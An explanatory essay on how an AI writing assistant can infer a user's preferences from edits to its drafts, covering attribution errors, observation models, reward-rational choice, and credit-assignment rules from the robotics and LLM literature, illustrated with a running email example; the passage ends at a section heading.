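# Learning a user's preferences from their edits, and the error of crediting the wrong cause

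## What an edit shows and what it leaves open

Many people now write with an assistant that runs on a large language model. The assistant drafts an email or a summary, and the user edits the draft before sending it. Learning from edits means using those edits to work out what the user wants, so that the next draft needs fewer changes. This requires no extra work from users, who would edit the draft anyway. But an edit usually has several possible explanations, and an assistant that settles on the wrong one will carry the mistake into later drafts.

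Suppose an assistant drafts a friendly 200-word email, in paragraphs, for a user named Mara to send to her manager. Mara sends 90 words in bullet points, with no small talk. She may prefer short emails, or she may prefer bullet points and have shortened the email only by switching to them. Her manager may skim emails, or her firm may have a template for them. Mara may have been in a hurry, or she may have cut a paragraph that was wrong and tidied up the rest. Each explanation fits what she sent, and more than one may be true, but they call for different drafts next time.

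| Why Mara edited | Next email to the same manager | First email to a new client |
|---|---|---|
| She likes brevity | Short, in any layout | Short, in any layout |
| She likes bullet points | Bulleted, at any length | Bulleted, at any length |
| This manager skims | Short and easy to scan | The usual friendly draft |
| She was in a hurry | The usual friendly draft | The usual friendly draft |
| A paragraph was wrong | The usual draft, with the facts right | The usual draft, with the facts right |
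| Her firm has a template | The template | The template, if it covers clients |

### The edit record and the preference behind it

An edit record consists of the context, the assistant's draft and the user's edited version. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) based their account of the problem on these three parts in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their context can include what is on the screen, the time and the user's calendar, as well as the user's request. If the user changes nothing, the edited version is the same as the draft.

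The assistant tries to infer the latent preference, which is what the user wants but has not stated. Gao and colleagues list several reasons why it stays hidden. It can vary with the reader, change over time, or depend on facts missing from the context. Users also may not know all their own preferences, or may leave them out of the request. For instance, the assistant may have no information about whether Mara's manager skims.

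A feature is a measurable property of a text or action, such as length, bullet points or warmth of tone. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve what the person wants. In its simplest form it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose Mara's has three features: length in hundreds of words, bullet points (1 if present, 0 if not) and small talk (likewise). Her edit changed these by −1.1, +1 and −1. If the assistant assumes only that she thought her version better than the draft, the weights must satisfy

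−1.1 × (weight on length) + (weight on bullets) − (weight on small talk) > 0.

Many different weights pass this test. Mara might care only about keeping emails short (−1, 0, 0), only about bullets (0, 1, 0), or only about avoiding small talk (0, 0, −1). She might even prefer longer emails but have a much stronger preference for bullets (0.5, 2, 0). A single inequality can't determine three weights, and real drafts differ in far more than three ways.

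Changing one feature can also change others. Taking out the small talk shortens the email whether or not Mara cares about its length. If she does not, length is an incidental feature, meaning one that changed in the edit but did not matter to her.

### Crediting the wrong cause

An assistant makes a wrong-feature error when it credits an edit to a feature that did not cause it. For example, Mara wanted brevity, but the assistant concludes that she likes bullets and gives her 250 words of bullet points the next week. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the same mistake with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and liberal arts focus. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and the standard statistical model of choice treats every such difference as an equally plausible contributor. Common sense rules out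 alphabetical order, but it helps less with Mara's edit, because brevity and bullet points are both sensible things to want.

In a wrong-scope error, by contrast, the assistant finds the right feature but applies it to readers, tasks or times it was not meant for. For example, Mara cut the small talk because this manager skims, and the assistant then strips the warmth from her condolence note to a colleague. Gao and colleagues built tests in which a user's preferences vary with the reader and the task. The same user wants informal emails to friends with no closing, but a professional greeting and closing in reports to superiors.

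In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that mixes lasting tastes with passing ones. They had a language model write comments on drafts, in which each requested change carried a hidden label, either reusable or specific to that request. They then trained small models, of roughly two to four billion parameters, to split the comments into single rules and keep only the reusable ones. The trained models beat the strongest rival method by 1.1 to 1.6 points on average score. Untrained models told to do the same sorting did not reliably beat models that kept no rules. Sorting edits should be even harder, because these comments put each requirement into words and Mara's edit does not.

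The two errors also take different evidence to detect. Seeing whether Mara trims a long bulleted email to the same manager would help the assistant distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for bullets. But no number of these emails would show what she prefers when writing to clients or friends.

### Edits, demonstrations and comparisons

Research on robots offers a useful way to compare edits with other kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes each kind by the options the person had. In a comparison, the person picks one of two behaviours. In a demonstration, the person does the whole task, so the options include everything they could have done. In a correction, the person chooses among possible changes to what the robot was already doing.

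Their example is a robot that must get past a rug to reach a goal. A person who chooses a path around the rug over a path across it shows that they want to spare the rug. The choice gives no information about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration does, because the person could have gone somewhere else. The robot can learn much the same about the rug from a correction as from a demonstration, but it learns nothing about the goal from the correction, because every corrected path still ends there.

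Mara's edit is a correction in this sense, and it does not test features that all her likely rewrites would have shared. If the draft put the request in the last line and she left it there, she may like it there or may never have thought of moving it. Starting from a draft may also change what she finds acceptable. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) relays the objection that a ready-made summary anchors people, who then look for the least work that gives a passable result.

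The edited version is therefore a poor guide to the ideal one. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) include this in their definition of coactive learning, in which the user returns something better than what the system offered, though not necessarily the best. Even improvement isn't guaranteed. When they used clicks to reorder the results of 16 students' web searches, human raters judged the reordered list more relevant for about 60% of queries and less relevant for about 10%, with no difference in the rest.

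The kind of evidence an edit resembles matters in practice. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit can serve as a text to imitate, as a pair in which the edited version is preferred to the draft, or as a cost, measured by how much the user changed. They compared the first two uses with simulated users, which were language models told to edit drafts as a person with a given preference would. Some corrected everything they disliked, while others corrected only part of it each time. The score was the number of words a thorough editor still had to insert, delete or substitute, divided by the length of the draft.

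On summaries, imitation cut that score from 0.95 to 0.54 after training on thorough edits, but only to 0.93 after training on partial ones. Learning from pairs cut it to 0.83 with partial edits but raised it to 1.08 with thorough ones, which is worse than no training. On emails, pairs did better than imitation in both conditions. So neither reading of an edit is a safe default, and the better choice depends partly on how thorough the editor was, which the assistant cannot directly know in Mara's case.

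Edits do leave fewer candidate causes than ordinary comparisons, because a revision keeps much of the original, while two texts that a model writes separately differ in many ways. When a stronger model revised a weaker model's answers in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the resulting pairs were far more alike than those in the other datasets tested. But that procedure was designed to create minimal contrasts, and Mara, who threw out more than half the words, was not trying to do that.

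### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a more general difficulty for any algorithm that learns from human behaviour. An inversion problem arises when the goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, that the behavioural data do not directly measure. The paper's example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders more and bigger bags, having learned what the owner will eat rather than what the owner wants to eat.

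Weak self-control is only one source of the gap. People also act from habit, without much thought, and they get tired. Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Constraints can also contribute, as Mara's template would. More data of the same kind does not close the gap. After seeing Mara shorten and bullet fifty emails to her manager, the assistant could predict her next edit very well without knowing whether taste, habit or the manager was the cause.

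If the assistant predicts Mara's edits well, it doesn't always need to know the reason for them. If she writes only to this manager and nothing else changes, short bulleted drafts will suit her whatever the reason. The reason matters when she writes to someone else. It also matters if she was always in a hurry, because the assistant would then reproduce the emails she had time for instead of drafting the ones she would have liked to send.

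There is some direct evidence of this problem. Gröner and Chiou asked people to revise machine-written summaries for children or for busy managers, and analysed the work of 30 of them. Participants often just cut parts out without rewording anything. The language model that inferred preferences from these edits correctly noted that a user had shortened the summary significantly, but it recorded very little about which parts were cut or why, and later summaries did not get shorter. Unedited drafts were no easier to interpret, since the summary could have been good or the participant could have not been trying. The sample is small, and the instructions told people not to take too long over each summary, which probably encouraged cutting, though plenty of office email is also written under time pressure.

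Deletion seems to be common in real email too. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of replies written on phones with AI suggestions, removing text was the most frequent edit on the app's first screen, with 25 instances compared with 11 of adding information. Deletions are especially hard to interpret because the user puts nothing in place of the deleted text. Schemes for classifying revisions often separate the purpose of a change from the action, according to the survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), but some of their categories, such as "copy-editing", are too broad to narrow down the purpose much.

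Asking the user why they made an edit helps only partly, because people can misjudge their own preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 50 people made 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as their most important reason, but the effort of composing the text predicted their choices and urgency did not. Predictions from their stated reasons were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions from their behaviour. The gap is modest, and the study concerned when people want help, not how they like their emails. Still, if Mara explains that she was in a hurry, the assistant should treat her explanation as further evidence, not as conclusive.

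Kleinberg et al. think an algorithm can be useful without recovering mental states perfectly. A pantry that confidently restocks the vegetables but treats the preference for Doritos as uncertain is already an improvement. Similarly, Mara's assistant should keep several explanations for an edit until there is evidence to distinguish them.

### A short history

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from observed behaviour. The ambiguity has been known since the field took shape in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Coactive learning, Shivaswamy and Joachims's 2012 model, assumes only that the user's behaviour is an improvement, not that it is optimal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell,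 Milli and colleagues treated even a reward function that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in the setting it was written for. In 2024, Gao and colleagues brought learning from edits to language-model drafts with PRELUDE, a framework for describing a user's preference in words, and CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), a 2025 method called PROSE extended the approach to richer preferences, which it infers from samples of a user's writing. In 2026, Misra and colleagues began a mathematical theory of learning from edits. Two other groups addressed the two errors more directly that year, though neither worked from edits. Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices between two options to study which feature drove a choice, and Wang and colleagues used comments in plain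 words to study which corrections should outlast the request.

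## Choosing a model of why people edit

To learn from an edit, an assistant has to assume something about how people edit. An observation model expresses this assumption as the probability of each edit a person might make, given each preference they might have. Suppose Mara leaves the last line of a draft email alone. If the assistant assumes that she fixes everything she dislikes, it will conclude that she likes the line, but if it assumes that she stops once the email is good enough to send, it will learn very little about whether she likes it.

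Given an observation model, the assistant can use Bayes' rule to compare explanations for an edit. It multiplies the probability it gave each explanation before seeing the edit by the probability of the edit under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues model a correction as an approximately rational choice. The better a correction serves what the person wants, the likelier they are to make it:

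P(correction | reward function) = exp(β × reward of that correction) ÷ Σ exp(β × reward of each possible correction)

The sum runs over every correction the person could have made. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. At β = 2, a correction worth one point more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a result within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

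The formula also needs a rule for interpreting a correction. When someone pushes a robot arm at one moment, Jeon and colleagues interpret the push as a whole new path, the one closest to the original that passes through the new point. Similarly, if Mara cuts the small talk from an email's opening line, the assistant must decide whether the cut applies only to that line or to small talk anywhere in the email.

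The list of possible corrections matters just as much. Suppose Mara made her edit because she likes either brevity or bullets, but not both. If she likes brevity, a short email scores 1 and a long one scores 0. If she likes bullets, a bulleted email scores 1 and one in paragraphs scores 0. The assistant starts with even odds on the two explanations and sets β to 2. The table gives the probability of the short bulleted email she sent, under four assumptions about what she could have sent.

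| What Mara could have sent | If she likes brevity | If she likes bullets | Posterior for bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long, bullets or paragraphs | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% |
| The same, but no long bulleted email | 0.47 | 0.79 | 63% |
| The same, but no short email in paragraphs | 0.79 | 0.47 | 37% |
| Only the draft or the version she sent | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |

The edit is the same in every row. In the second row, the assistant assumes that bulleted emails are always short. Under that assumption, someone who likes bullets could only have sent a short bulleted email, while someone who likes brevity could also have sent short paragraphs. So the bullets in Mara's email count as evidence that she likes bullets. The last row matches what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement, where the only alternative to the new version is the old one.

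More edits can make this kind of mistake worse. Jeon and colleagues combine separate pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. If Mara makes the same edit ten times, an assistant that wrongly rules out long bulleted emails will go from 63% to over 99% sure that she likes bullets. An assistant that considers all four versions will stay at 50%.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

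They also ran simulations in which a person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot had a wrong list of the routes open to the person, but the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested. The heaviest losses came when the best route was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person had routes that the robot's list left out. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

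One simulation used a more natural mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava altogether, so it drew badly wrong conclusions. An assistant could make the same mistake about Mara if her phone's email app has no button for bullets and it takes her plain paragraphs as a decision against using them.

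The alternatives can also include actions other than editing. Mara could have asked for a new draft or started again from scratch. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of one kind of feedback over another is itself evidence. Mara's choice to edit suggests that the draft was worth keeping, at least as a starting point.

### Effort and partial edits

The basic formula treats every correction as equally easy to make. A simple remedy is to subtract the effort of each correction from its reward. Leaving the text alone then has an advantage because it takes no effort.

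Suppose a draft puts the request in the last line and Mara leaves it there. Moving it would make the email one point better if she dislikes it there, and one point worse if she likes it there. With β at 2 and even odds to begin with, the posterior probability that she likes it there depends heavily on the effort of moving it:

| Effort of moving the request | Probability that she likes it where it is |
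|---|---|
| 0 points | 88% |
| 1 point | 66% |
| 2 points | 53% |

An unedited passage is therefore weak evidence of approval, and it gets weaker as editing gets harder. Edits, however, are stronger evidence of dislike when they take more effort. If Mara moves the request when doing so takes one point of effort, the odds that she disliked its original position are about 28 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 if moving it took no effort. Similarly, a quick deletion is weaker evidence of how much she minded than a careful rewrite.

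Lowering β does not have the same effect as accounting for effort. A low β makes all kinds of mistakes more likely, including changes that make the email worse, while effort only makes people more likely to leave the draft as it is.

The assistant also needs to know when the user stops editing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticizes PRELUDE, the test framework by Gao and colleagues, because its simulated user edits a draft only if it is unsatisfactory. A draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences may therefore go unedited, just like one that meets all of them. The assistant can't tell the two drafts apart, and it isn't penalized for the preferences the first one misses.

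People also change things without meaning to. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes how people who push a robot arm with many joints also shift parts of its movement that they did not mean to change. If the robot treats the whole correction as deliberate, it learns things that the person must undo with further corrections.

### Three readings of the same edit

Misra and colleagues interpret an edit in three ways: as a text to imitate, as a better version of the draft, or as a cost. Each interpretation assumes something different about how people edit.

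Imitation makes the assistant more likely to write the edited version in the same context, and it does not use the draft. Imitation works well if users usually edit until they have what they want.

Misra and colleagues learn from pairs of drafts and edited versions using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. This assumes only that the edit improved the draft.

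Under the cost reading, a separate model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, and the assistant then learns to write drafts predicted to need little. These predictions are unreliable for unfamiliar drafts, so in the theory the assistant uses the highest estimate of editing that still fits the data. This reading assumes that worse drafts get more editing, but correcting a wrong date may take one word even if the mistake would have made Mara's manager miss a meeting. Edit distance also counts 110 deleted words the same as 110 added ones.

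None of these readings shows which feature caused the edit. An assistant that imitates Mara's email will copy both its bullets and its brevity, and one that learns from the pair can credit either feature. The cost reading does not use the content of the change at all.

### The balance equation

To prove anything about these methods, Misra and colleagues need an observation model for the user. Its main part is what they call the balance equation:

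q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) ÷ π\*(y | x)

Here x is the context, and y and y′ are two possible texts. q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user turns y into y′. π\*(y | x) is the probability that an ideal assistant, which keeps expected editing low without straying too far from the original model, would write y. Suppose the ideal assistant would write Mara's 90-word email four times as often as the 200-word one. The equation then requires her to be four times as likely to cut the long email to the short one as to expand the short one into the long one.

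The equation justifies learning from pairs because it implies that the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their expected editing costs, which is the form DPO requires.

But the equation doesn't account for some edits taking more effort than others. If the ideal assistant would write both emails equally often, the equation requires Mara to expand the short one as often as she cuts the long one. She would probably cut more often, since deleting 110 words is much quicker than writing them. An assistant using the equation would then wrongly conclude that she prefers short emails.

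Misra and colleagues add a second condition, that the user must have at least some minimum probability, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible response. Together, the two conditions guarantee that editing brings texts closer to the ideal. If γ is 0.25, the distribution of edited texts is at most 75% as far from the ideal distribution as the distribution of drafts was. The worked example of a user who meets both conditions is artificial, because this user gives the best response with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random from all the responses, regardless of the draft.

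### What the bounds say

The bounds give how many edits are enough to bring the assistant within a chosen error, ε, of the ideal. For all three readings, this number grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many edits. The other factors that affect the number differ between readings.

| Reading | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|
| Text to imitate | How far the drafts are from ideal, and how often users reach the best response |
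| Better than the draft | How well the pairs cover the texts that the trained assistant might write |
| Cost of the draft | Whether the original model sometimes writes near-ideal drafts, and how complicated the cost function is |

The error of imitation can be as large as ε plus a term proportional to (1 − γ) × D, where D is the distance between the drafts and the ideal. More data of the same kind cannot remove the second term. If users only partly fix poor drafts, the assistant learns to write partly fixed drafts. Learning from pairs does not have this term, but it can need a great many edits if the pairs cover too little. The bounds for imitation and pairs rely on the balance equation, while the bound for cost does not.

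Imitation can get past its limit if it is repeated. Misra and colleagues analyse a version in which the assistant trains on the edited texts, writes new drafts and gets new edits. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − γ, apart from errors due to limited data. With γ at 0.25, five rounds would leave less than a quarter of the original distance. The result depends on every draft having a real chance of becoming the best response.

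### Combining the readings

In the experiments, an assistant with 8 billion parameters learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The simulated users were thorough or partial editors in training, but always thorough in the test. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost reading on its own, because it was hard to implement.

They tested two ways of combining methods. The first trains one model on the sum of the imitation and pair objectives. The second trains an imitation model, a pair model and a combined model, then switches between them during use. It usually picks the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tries the others.

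As before, a lower score means less editing. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall from the best method in any one condition, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
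| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation did worse after partial edits, which fits the theory, though the effect was small for emails. The theory does not explain why pairs did worse on summaries when the training edits were more thorough. This may be partly because the models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off the repetition, but they may not have removed all its effects.

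Training on both objectives worked far better than either alone for summaries. For emails it was no better than pairs, and with partial edits it was barely better than no training. Switching was not the best method in any of the four conditions. Its largest shortfall was slightly smaller than joint training's (0.159 against 0.161), a difference well within the variation between runs. The same pattern appeared when a different language model played the test user, with shortfalls of 0.086 and 0.096. Switching is best seen as a way to limit the worst shortfall when an assistant doesn't know how thoroughly its user edits.

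Because the users were simulated, these results can't show whether real people edit in the way the balance equation requires.

### When the draft shapes the edit

A draft can also influence what the user then writes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated user who wants a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs in a style suited to young children. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer format, so it drafts four questions with answers.

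The user then edits the draft for children, changing the hot dog to "a yummy snack" and the toppings to "fun stuff". It keeps all four questions, with only small changes of wording. When the same simulated user summarises the article without a draft, it writes two short paragraphs with no questions. The question format came from the assistant's mistake, but in the edited text it looks like the user's choice.

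This single example does not show how often people are swayed in this way, but it does show what an assistant can learn from the same mistake under each of the three readings. An assistant that imitates the edited summary will learn the question-and-answer format. One that learns from the pair gets no direct evidence about the format, because both texts share it, and no reason to drop it. Under the cost reading, the format looks harmless because the user spent no effort removing it.

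Repeated rounds of training would not necessarily help. If users never remove the format once it is in a draft, γ is zero for those drafts, and the guarantee that editing moves texts towards the ideal no longer holds. The next draft would again contain questions, and the user would leave them in.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoid the problem by not using edits. In PLUME, the test framework they built to replace PRELUDE, the user and the assistant each do the task separately, and the assistant compares the two results. Text that Mara writes alone can reveal preferences about features that a draft would have already set for her, such as where the request goes. It is also informative when the assistant's draft would have been good enough to send unchanged.

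A drawback is that Mara has to write the whole email herself, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do. Her old emails could supply some of this text without extra work. But she wrote them for particular readers, sometimes in a hurry or from a template, so they are hard to interpret for many of the same reasons as her edits. And if she now drafts everything with the assistant, the emails she wrote without it will gradually go out of date.

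Separately written texts are also harder to compare. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a language model write two haiku about hot dogs from the same instruction and a one-sentence summary from a different instruction. By edit distance, the first haiku was slightly closer to the summary than to the other haiku (16 changes against 17). In a test on PRELUDE's tasks, they gave assistants versions of a user's preferences that varied in accuracy. When the user edited the assistant's text, more accurate preferences went with less editing (a correlation of −0.43). When the user wrote from scratch, the correlation between accuracy and the distance between the two texts was only −0.09. Much of the difference between two separate texts is chance, so the assistant needs a better measure than the number of changed words.

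Learning from both Mara's own emails and her edits may therefore work better than learning from either alone. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Their method can also account for the time a person spends giving feedback. By analogy, the assistant could start with a few emails that Mara wrote alone, then learn the details from her edits. It would need to allow for the possibility that she kept a format it introduced only because it was already there.

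### What people say and show about why they revise

An observation model should also reflect how often people edit for each kind of reason. If most edits correct facts or grammar, an assistant should be slow to attribute any one edit to taste. Evidence on how common each reason is remains limited, and most of it comes from formal writing.

*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) collected revisions to Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and scientific abstracts. Annotators labeled each of 4,018 edits with a single purpose.

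| Purpose | What it covers | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Making the text more formal, concise or readable | 39.9% |
| Fluency | Fixing grammatical errors | 23.4% |
| Changed meaning | Adding or updating information | 22.3% |
| Coherence | Making the text more consistent and better linked | 9.8% |
| Style | Conveying the writer's preferences, such as tone, emotion and voice | 3.2% |
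| Other | Anything else | 1.4% |

Only about 3% of the edits were about style in this narrow sense. But the clarity category includes concision and formality, which an assistant might try to learn about Mara. Counting every clarity edit as a matter of taste would raise the share to 43%, so the true figure for these texts could be anywhere between the two.

The three annotators often disagreed about how to label an edit. They were not unanimous on 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits, and about 30% of the dissenting labels were for style. Overall agreement was moderate, even after linguists had relabelled the hardest cases. The labels may also understate changes of content. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), which extended the dataset, found that many of the edits in the original dataset had changed the meaning.

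*CASIMIR* (2024), a much larger collection of revised scientific articles, gives a different breakdown. In it, 42% of the edits changed content, 23% corrected grammar and typing errors, 20% changed format and 15% changed language. Some of the format changes may be errors from converting PDF files. The share of content edits is probably larger than in similar collections because *CASIMIR* includes earlier versions of articles, which authors were still changing substantially.

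In most work of this kind, outsiders infer an edit's purpose from the text and usually choose only one, though Mara's edit could easily have had two. Some collections come closer to recording the writer's own reasons. According to *Making Revisions Understandable*, several pair edits with the editors' comments, and one includes authors' replies to peer reviewers describing what they changed. But even these explanations were written for others to read, and a scientist answering a reviewer has good reason to present every change as an improvement.

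These figures don't apply directly to email, because the writers were revising articles for the public, often with other people, whereas Mara is adapting an assistant's draft for her manager. Du and colleagues left email for future work. Still, changes of content account for at least a fifth of the edits in both collections. An assistant that considers only taste cannot conclude that Mara cut a paragraph because it was wrong, so it will infer a preference from the cut whether or not she has one.

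## Dividing credit among features that changed together

With many features, an assistant can't work out the probability of an edit under every possible set of weights. It can instead keep one best guess at the weights and adjust it after each edit, which takes less computation. It then has to decide how to divide the adjustment among the features that changed.

### The all-at-once rule

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Dylan Losey and colleagues derived a simple rule for robots that people correct by hand. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes its arm down. The robot works out the new path that the push implies, measures the features of both paths, and updates its weights:

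new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected version − features of the original)

The number α sets how far one correction moves the weights. A feature gains weight if the correction increased it and loses weight if the correction decreased it. If the push brought the cup closer to the table, closeness to the table gains weight, and the robot keeps the cup lower for the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning, because every feature that changed gets an update.

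The rule follows from Bayes' rule and two simplifications. The observation model is the familiar one, with effort subtracted from reward. An exact probability would require a sum over every path the person could have wanted, which takes too long while someone is holding the arm. An approximation to that sum leaves

P(correction | weights) ≈ exp(reward of corrected path − reward of original path − effort)

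The other simplification is to keep only the most probable weights instead of the whole posterior. Before any corrections, the robot assumes that the true weights lie near its starting weights, following a bell curve with variance α. After one correction, the most probable weights are the ones that maximize

reward of corrected path − reward of original path − (distance from starting weights)² ÷ 2α

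The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The gap between the two rewards grows at a constant rate as weight moves towards the features that increased, but the penalty for distance grows at an increasing rate. The two rates are equal when each weight has moved by α times the change in its feature, which is the update rule.

This derivation assumes that the person wanted everything about the corrected path, so the robot credits each feature in proportion to how much it changed, without identifying which feature the person had in mind.

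### Mara's weights after three edits

Suppose Mara's assistant scores each draft from 0 to 1 on brevity, bullets and warmth, starts with every weight at zero and sets α to 0.4. Mara cares only about brevity, but her edit raises brevity by 0.5, adds bullets (+1) and lowers warmth by 0.5. The next two drafts have bullets but are still too long, so she trims each one, raising brevity by 0.5 each time and changing nothing else.

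| | Brevity | Bullets | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first edit | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After the second edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After the third edit | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

After the first edit, bullets have twice the weight of brevity only because they changed twice as much. The later edits triple the weight on brevity but leave the weight on bullets at 0.4, because the number of bullets didn't change. The weight on bullets would fall only if Mara turned bullets back into paragraphs, which she has no reason to do because she doesn't mind them.

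The leftover credit can still lead the assistant to choose the wrong draft, even when brevity has the largest weight. Suppose the assistant is choosing between a long email with bullets and an equally warm one in paragraphs that scores 0.5 higher on brevity. The bullets are worth 0.4 and the extra brevity is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the assistant writes the long email, though Mara would have wanted the short one. The negative weight on warmth will also make her emails colder, whoever they are for.

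The division of credit also depends on the units. If the assistant had counted length in words, the first edit would have changed it by 110, and length would have received nearly all the credit, correctly but only by luck. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive, but it is harder to say how much warmth is equivalent to a set of bullet points.

### What coactive learning guarantees

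When α is 1, the update is the same as the preference perceptron, the basic algorithm that Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed for coactive learning. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) had already adapted that algorithm to robots. Earlier robots used a correction to do better on the next attempt, while the robot in *Physical Interaction as Communication* changes its behavior during the current one.

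The connection is useful because the perceptron has a guarantee about regret, which is the gap in value between the best possible output and the one the user was shown. If every edit closes at least a fixed fraction of that gap, the upper limit on average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many edits halve that limit. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in general. In the 2016 work on robots, edits only have to be improvements on average.

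But the guarantee covers only the value of the outputs, so the weights can stay wrong. If Mara writes only to her manager and a short bulleted email is always possible, weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 will give her drafts she is happy with, and regret will be zero even though two of the three weights are wrong. The wrong weights start to matter when brevity and bullets conflict, or when she writes to someone new. Her edits would then improve the assistant, but the guarantee covers an average over many rounds, and she may write some kinds of email, such as condolence notes, only once a year.

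### Crediting one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with unintended corrections, such as tilting a cup while pushing it towards a table, by assuming that each correction was meant to change a single feature. The robot decides which feature that was, updates its weight by the usual amount and leaves the other weights alone. It can pick a different feature a moment later, so a person can still change several during a task.

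To pick the feature, the robot calculates how its best path would change if each feature in turn had a little more weight. It compares each predicted change with the correction by multiplying the two changes for each feature and adding up the results, then picks the feature with the largest total, ignoring its sign. Calculating the predicted changes takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that extra weight on a feature mainly changes that feature. The robot can then pick whichever feature the correction changed most.

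For Mara's first edit, the result depends entirely on the pick:

| Rule | Brevity | Bullets | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| One at a time, picking brevity | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One at a time, picking bullets | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the assistant picks brevity, the one thing Mara cares about, it makes no wrong-feature error. But the shortcut picks bullets because they changed most, so brevity gets no credit, whereas the all-at-once rule gave it some. Picking bullets still has the advantage of leaving warmth at zero, so her emails to friends stay friendly.

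The full comparison might have picked correctly. Suppose when the assistant gives brevity more weight, its drafts also gain bullets and lose warmth, so the three features change by +0.6, +0.6 and −0.5. Giving bullets more weight changes only bullets, by +1. The total for brevity is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.15, while the total for bullets is 1. The assistant picks brevity because Mara's edit looks like what someone who wanted brevity would produce. The shortcut leaves out which features tend to change together. An assistant that drafts emails has more time than a robot in someone's grip, so it could estimate these patterns by writing the same email under different weights.

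Either rule can credit only the features on the assistant's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports that updating when the real cause is not on the list leads to significant unintended learning.

### Trying both rules on a robot arm

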